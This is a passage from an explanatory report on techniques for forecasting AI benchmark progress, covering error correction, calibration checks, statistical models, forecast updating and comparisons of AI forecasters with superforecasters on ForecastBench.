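The last column adds up to 18 points, close to the actual rise of 19.3. The list included most of the important sources of improvement, but it left out general training data and the possibility that some changes would lower the score. The record-setting version of GPT-4 had much less mathematical fine-tuning than Minerva, which probably lowered its score a little. Steinhardt had expected the gain in reasoning to come from better prompts, but it came from OpenAI training the model on its own correct solutions.

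The total was about right partly because these errors cancelled out. The list's contribution is also hard to isolate, since the trend had already given 71%, so the forecast is only weak evidence that adding up improvements makes forecasts more accurate. However, the written list let Steinhardt see which parts of his reasoning were wrong, which he could not have learned from a median alone.

Forecasters who use this method should give each improvement a probability as well as a size. For instance, Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that a new model would combine the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, which would add 6.7 points on MMLU, so the expected gain is 4.4 points. Simply adding the gains can overestimate the total, because improvements can overlap and each adds fewer points as a score nears its ceiling.

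### Imagining that the forecast has failed

Forecasters can also imagine that the date has passed and the result was far above their forecast, then write down the most likely reasons. They do the same for a result far below it, estimate how likely each scenario is, and adjust the distribution if its tails give these scenarios too little probability.

Many respondents to AI Digest's survey expected companies to keep their Cybench scores secret. Imagining a published score of 82% might have shown them the flaw in that argument. This is easy to see in hindsight, though, and the method can only reveal possibilities the forecaster can think of.

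Steinhardt's lessons from 2023 are a useful starting list. A new model can be better in one respect and worse in another. Training data can improve along with model size. Companies may use unreported techniques, and nobody may have tested a known improvement on the benchmark. Steinhardt thought several published techniques would have raised the MMLU record, but nobody had formally documented their effect on that benchmark.

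The argument for using this method on AI questions is mostly common sense. Hypermind's contest, the 2022 tournament and AI Digest's survey did not compare people who used the method with people who did not, so their results cannot show whether it helps.

### Wider intervals and practice

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, many of them as 90% intervals. One question was what share of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

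Carlini's *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) showed that many of these intervals had to be wrong whatever the answers turned out to be. On the programming question, no possible result was inside more than half of the intervals, so at most half of the readers could be right. Yet each reader was supposed to be 90% sure and could have answered "0 to 100%". A calibrated group might be this divided on one question, but Carlini found overconfidence on every question.

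Any organiser can run this check as soon as a survey closes, by counting how many intervals contain each possible result. The check gives good evidence that Carlini's readers, who chose to take part, were overconfident. AI Digest's respondents did much better on the 2025 benchmarks, but they forecast only one year ahead and could skip the interval if they were unsure how to answer.

The simplest correction is to widen the interval by a fixed factor, preferably in logits so that it stays between 0% and 100%. For a record score, most of the extra width should go at the top, because the record can't fall. Widening every interval by the same factor would be a mistake for a group like AI Digest's forecasters, whose intervals were already about right.

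Practising calibration may also help. Steinhardt and the tournament experts gave similar median forecasts for the 2024 MATH score (80.7% and 80%), but his 95th percentile was higher (97.5%, compared with 95%). He attributed this mainly to having practised calibration more. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Barnett's similar question resolved at 94.8%, just below both percentiles, so the result hardly tests Steinhardt's explanation.

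Steinhardt had earlier thought, based on hallway conversations, that AI experts underestimated progress more than generalist forecasters did. The experts did better in the tournament, where they had to write down numbers and could win a little money. But experts who agree to make formal forecasts may be better forecasters to begin with, so the result doesn't show that the format improved anyone's judgement.

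### Correcting for past misses

Forecasters can use a record of past errors to shift a new forecast, widen it, or both. Hypermind's contest is a real example, because the platform produced forecasts for the same benchmarks in successive years.

To adjust the 2023 forecasts, a forecaster can convert each 2022 forecast and result to logits and subtract the forecast from the result. The differences were +1.94 for MATH, +0.44 for MMLU, +0.12 for Something Something v2 and −0.18 for adversarial CIFAR-10, an average of +0.58. The forecaster can then add some or all of that average to the logits of the 2023 forecasts and convert them back to percentages.

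| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's median | 64.1% | 72.5% | 9.7 |
| Shifted by the average of all four misses | 76% | 83% | 5.2 |
| Shifted by the average for MATH and MMLU only | 85% | 90% | 9.6 |
| Shifted by a quarter of the average of all four | 67% | 75% | 6.7 |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% | |

Basing the correction on all four benchmarks nearly halves the average miss. Basing it on only the two famous underpredictions doubles the correction and removes almost all of the benefit, because the corrected MATH forecast is then 16 points too high. Much of that error comes from counting one surprise twice, because Hypermind's forecasters had already raised their MATH forecast sharply after seeing Minerva.

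To decide how much of the average miss to apply, a forecaster can multiply it by

n / (n + k)

where n is the number of independent misses and k is how many the forecaster would need before trusting the record as much as the assumption of no bias. Four misses with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.6 independent ones. If k is 5, the fraction is 24%, which gives the "quarter" row in the table. The larger correction did better here, but with only two results to check, that may be luck.

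Widening the intervals is safer when the direction of the next error is uncertain. The typical size of the four misses (their root mean square) was 1.0 logits. An 80% interval based on that spread, with the existing record as its lower limit, would have reached 87% for MATH and 90% for MMLU. Both intervals would have contained the actual results, but they would also have been very wide, mainly because of the single miss on MATH.

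Forecasters should base corrections on how earlier forecasts did on similar questions. In the Open Philanthropy tournament on Metaculus, shifting forecasts upward would probably have improved those for benchmarks but worsened those for computing power and publications. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's August review of her own forecasts, similarly found that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, but logistics and video were roughly on track.

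Forecasters should also use a range of paces when they predict dates. The AI Futures Project first estimated that progress in 2025 was at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later put the figure at 75%. An event that the scenario places two years after its start would take 3.1 years at the first pace and 2.7 years at the second.

### Statistical models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted scores for January 2026 without asking forecasters for their opinions. They used each model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. From that rating, called an Elo rating, they predicted the benchmark score:

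Elo = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × Elo + b)))

They fitted the first line to the best models available at each date and the second curve to all models with scores. They preferred release dates to training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) because companies had stopped publishing compute figures for most leading models.

Before making the forecasts, they tested six versions of the method on 38 older models. Each test used only earlier models to predict later ones. The table shows the typical errors for the best models, in percentage points.

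| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a combined score on other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The combined score did best, but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo because it was available for almost every leading model. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

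The software around a model made a large difference to its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple setups and for the best published results.

| Benchmark | Simple setup | Best published results | AI Digest's median respondent | Result at the end of 2025 |
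|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The statistical forecasts of the best results on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were slightly closer than the human median. Both the statistical and human forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the human forecast was far better. The statistical forecast there was based only on METR's scores for eight systems, and METR had put little effort into getting those systems to perform their best.

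The forecasts of dates were also mixed. The model predicted 90% on SWE-bench Verified by about March 2026, and the record passed that level in the first half of the year. It predicted that AI would match the experts' reference solutions on RE-Bench around December 2026, which was about a year too late, though the wide 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them almost entirely to models that came before reasoning models. Ho and colleagues had the same problem with their capability scale. To test a worst case, they made a forecast using data only up to October 2024, when reasoning models were just arriving. Every model that raised the record after that date was a reasoning model.

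Another approach is to predict one benchmark from another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a line to 34 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

A model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified should therefore score about 87% on GPQA. But the 95% interval extends 16.2 points either side, from 71% to 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. The typical error is 8.2 points, partly because Google's models were relatively stronger on the science questions and Anthropic's on coding. Such a line can estimate a missing score for an existing model, but predicting a future score also requires a forecast of the other benchmark.

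Two other approaches try to make better use of limited data. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* models how the size of each new record depends on how many came before. Its model beat a forecast of no improvement for video game speed records, but machine learning benchmarks have much shorter histories. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses transcripts of models solving easy tasks to predict their performance on harder ones. This method can also fail when a new model works very differently from earlier ones.

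Missing data limits all of these methods. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record for 62 AI systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 systems whose weights were not public, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. Leaving out systems with missing data could bias a forecast, because the companies that keep their figures secret are not a random sample.

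Changes to a measure can also look like progress. METR revised its time horizon tests, and Costa compared seven models measured on both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake part of this difference for faster growth. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference between two versions of a test would take roughly 23 to 31 models measured on both.

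### Updating

A forecaster who updates regularly should write down the current forecast, decide how surprising each new result is, and change the forecast by a matching amount. The last step is difficult. For example, LEAP's median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but a model reached 3.1 hours in May.

If that model had only brought forward progress that was coming anyway, 3.4 hours could still be right. If growth instead continued from 3.1 hours at the expert's implied pace of doubling about every seven months, the year would end at about 6.6 hours. A forecaster who found these outcomes equally likely might choose a median of about 4.7 hours, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, with an interval wide enough to include both.

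There is a way to check whether a forecaster updates too much or too little. A calibrated forecaster can't know in advance which way the next revision will go, since otherwise they should already have made it. For a yes/no question that starts at probability p, the squared changes up to and including the final answer should add up on average to

p(1 − p)

For a forecast that starts at 20%, the expected sum of squared changes is 0.16. Moving from 20% to 40% and back twice already adds up to 0.16 before the question resolves. Over many questions, an average total above the expected value suggests that the forecaster overreacts, and one below it suggests that they update too slowly.

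The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. By January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI had moved about three and a half years later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The project's 16 August update added two methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

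One would expect calibrated forecasters to revise their forecasts in both directions, but someone who overreacts to every new model would do the same. The milestones have not happened yet, so it is too early to tell whether the revisions made the forecasts more accurate.

LEAP's panel has moved mostly in one direction. In its first and eighth surveys, nine months apart, people forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology as important as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took both surveys:

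| Group | First survey | Eighth survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

After revising their forecasts, the superforecasters ended up almost exactly where the experts had started. If this kept happening, superforecasters could improve their forecasts by moving towards the experts sooner. But one revision isn't enough to establish a pattern, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

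Updating makes a forecast more accurate by the closing date, since less can happen in the time left. To judge how well someone updates, an evaluator should compare forecasts made on the same day or average each person's score over the whole life of the question.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can update thousands of forecasts a day, so all of these methods would take less work if the systems were accurate enough. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. Every question is about a future event, so a system can't have learned the answer in training.

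In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones and searches for recent information. It also combines forecasts, as human organisers do, by collecting them from several models and having another model weigh their reasoning.

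If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were about 15%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but they don't rule out a modest human lead.

Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update in teams. They also answered different questions from those given to today's AI systems, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. The institute accepts that comparing the two groups this way becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same weakness if superforecasters again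 work alone and answer only once.

A second objection is that the AI systems may be copying market forecasts. Half of ForecastBench is meant to test judgement with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* says that systems in the main tournament see the current market forecast for these questions. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Copying a good market is a sensible way to score well, but it adds no information beyond the market forecast. However, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions, the first to do so.

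Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Its *FutureEval Spring results* covers 173 AI systems and 297 questions from early 2026. As in the summer contest, the professionals' lead was so small that it could have been due to chance. So the evidence that AI has roughly caught up on short-term questions doesn't depend on the 2024 forecasts.

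LEAP's panel had expected AI to take longer to match superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median dates for AI to beat the superforecasters' score as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. AI has only matched that score so far, so even the 2028 forecast could still prove right. Unusually, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did.

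AI systems' results on ForecastBench may not show how well they forecast AI progress, because its automatically generated questions are about things like armed conflicts, share prices and economic statistics, where past data is usually a good guide. Astral Codex Ten reports that in early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If OpenAI's published proof counts as a solution, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

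Some forecasting specialists told Astral Codex Ten that all the underestimates since 2022 may be one large, correlated error. Others suspect that the usual method, which makes small adjustments to a historical base rate, works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (the steady gains from training larger models on more data). An AI system that learned the usual method from human forecasters would share its weaknesses, and combining several such systems would not remove them.

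Telling the system to expect faster progress doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that when an AI forecaster is asked to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress, it raises its estimates on every AI question, regardless of what those views imply for each one.
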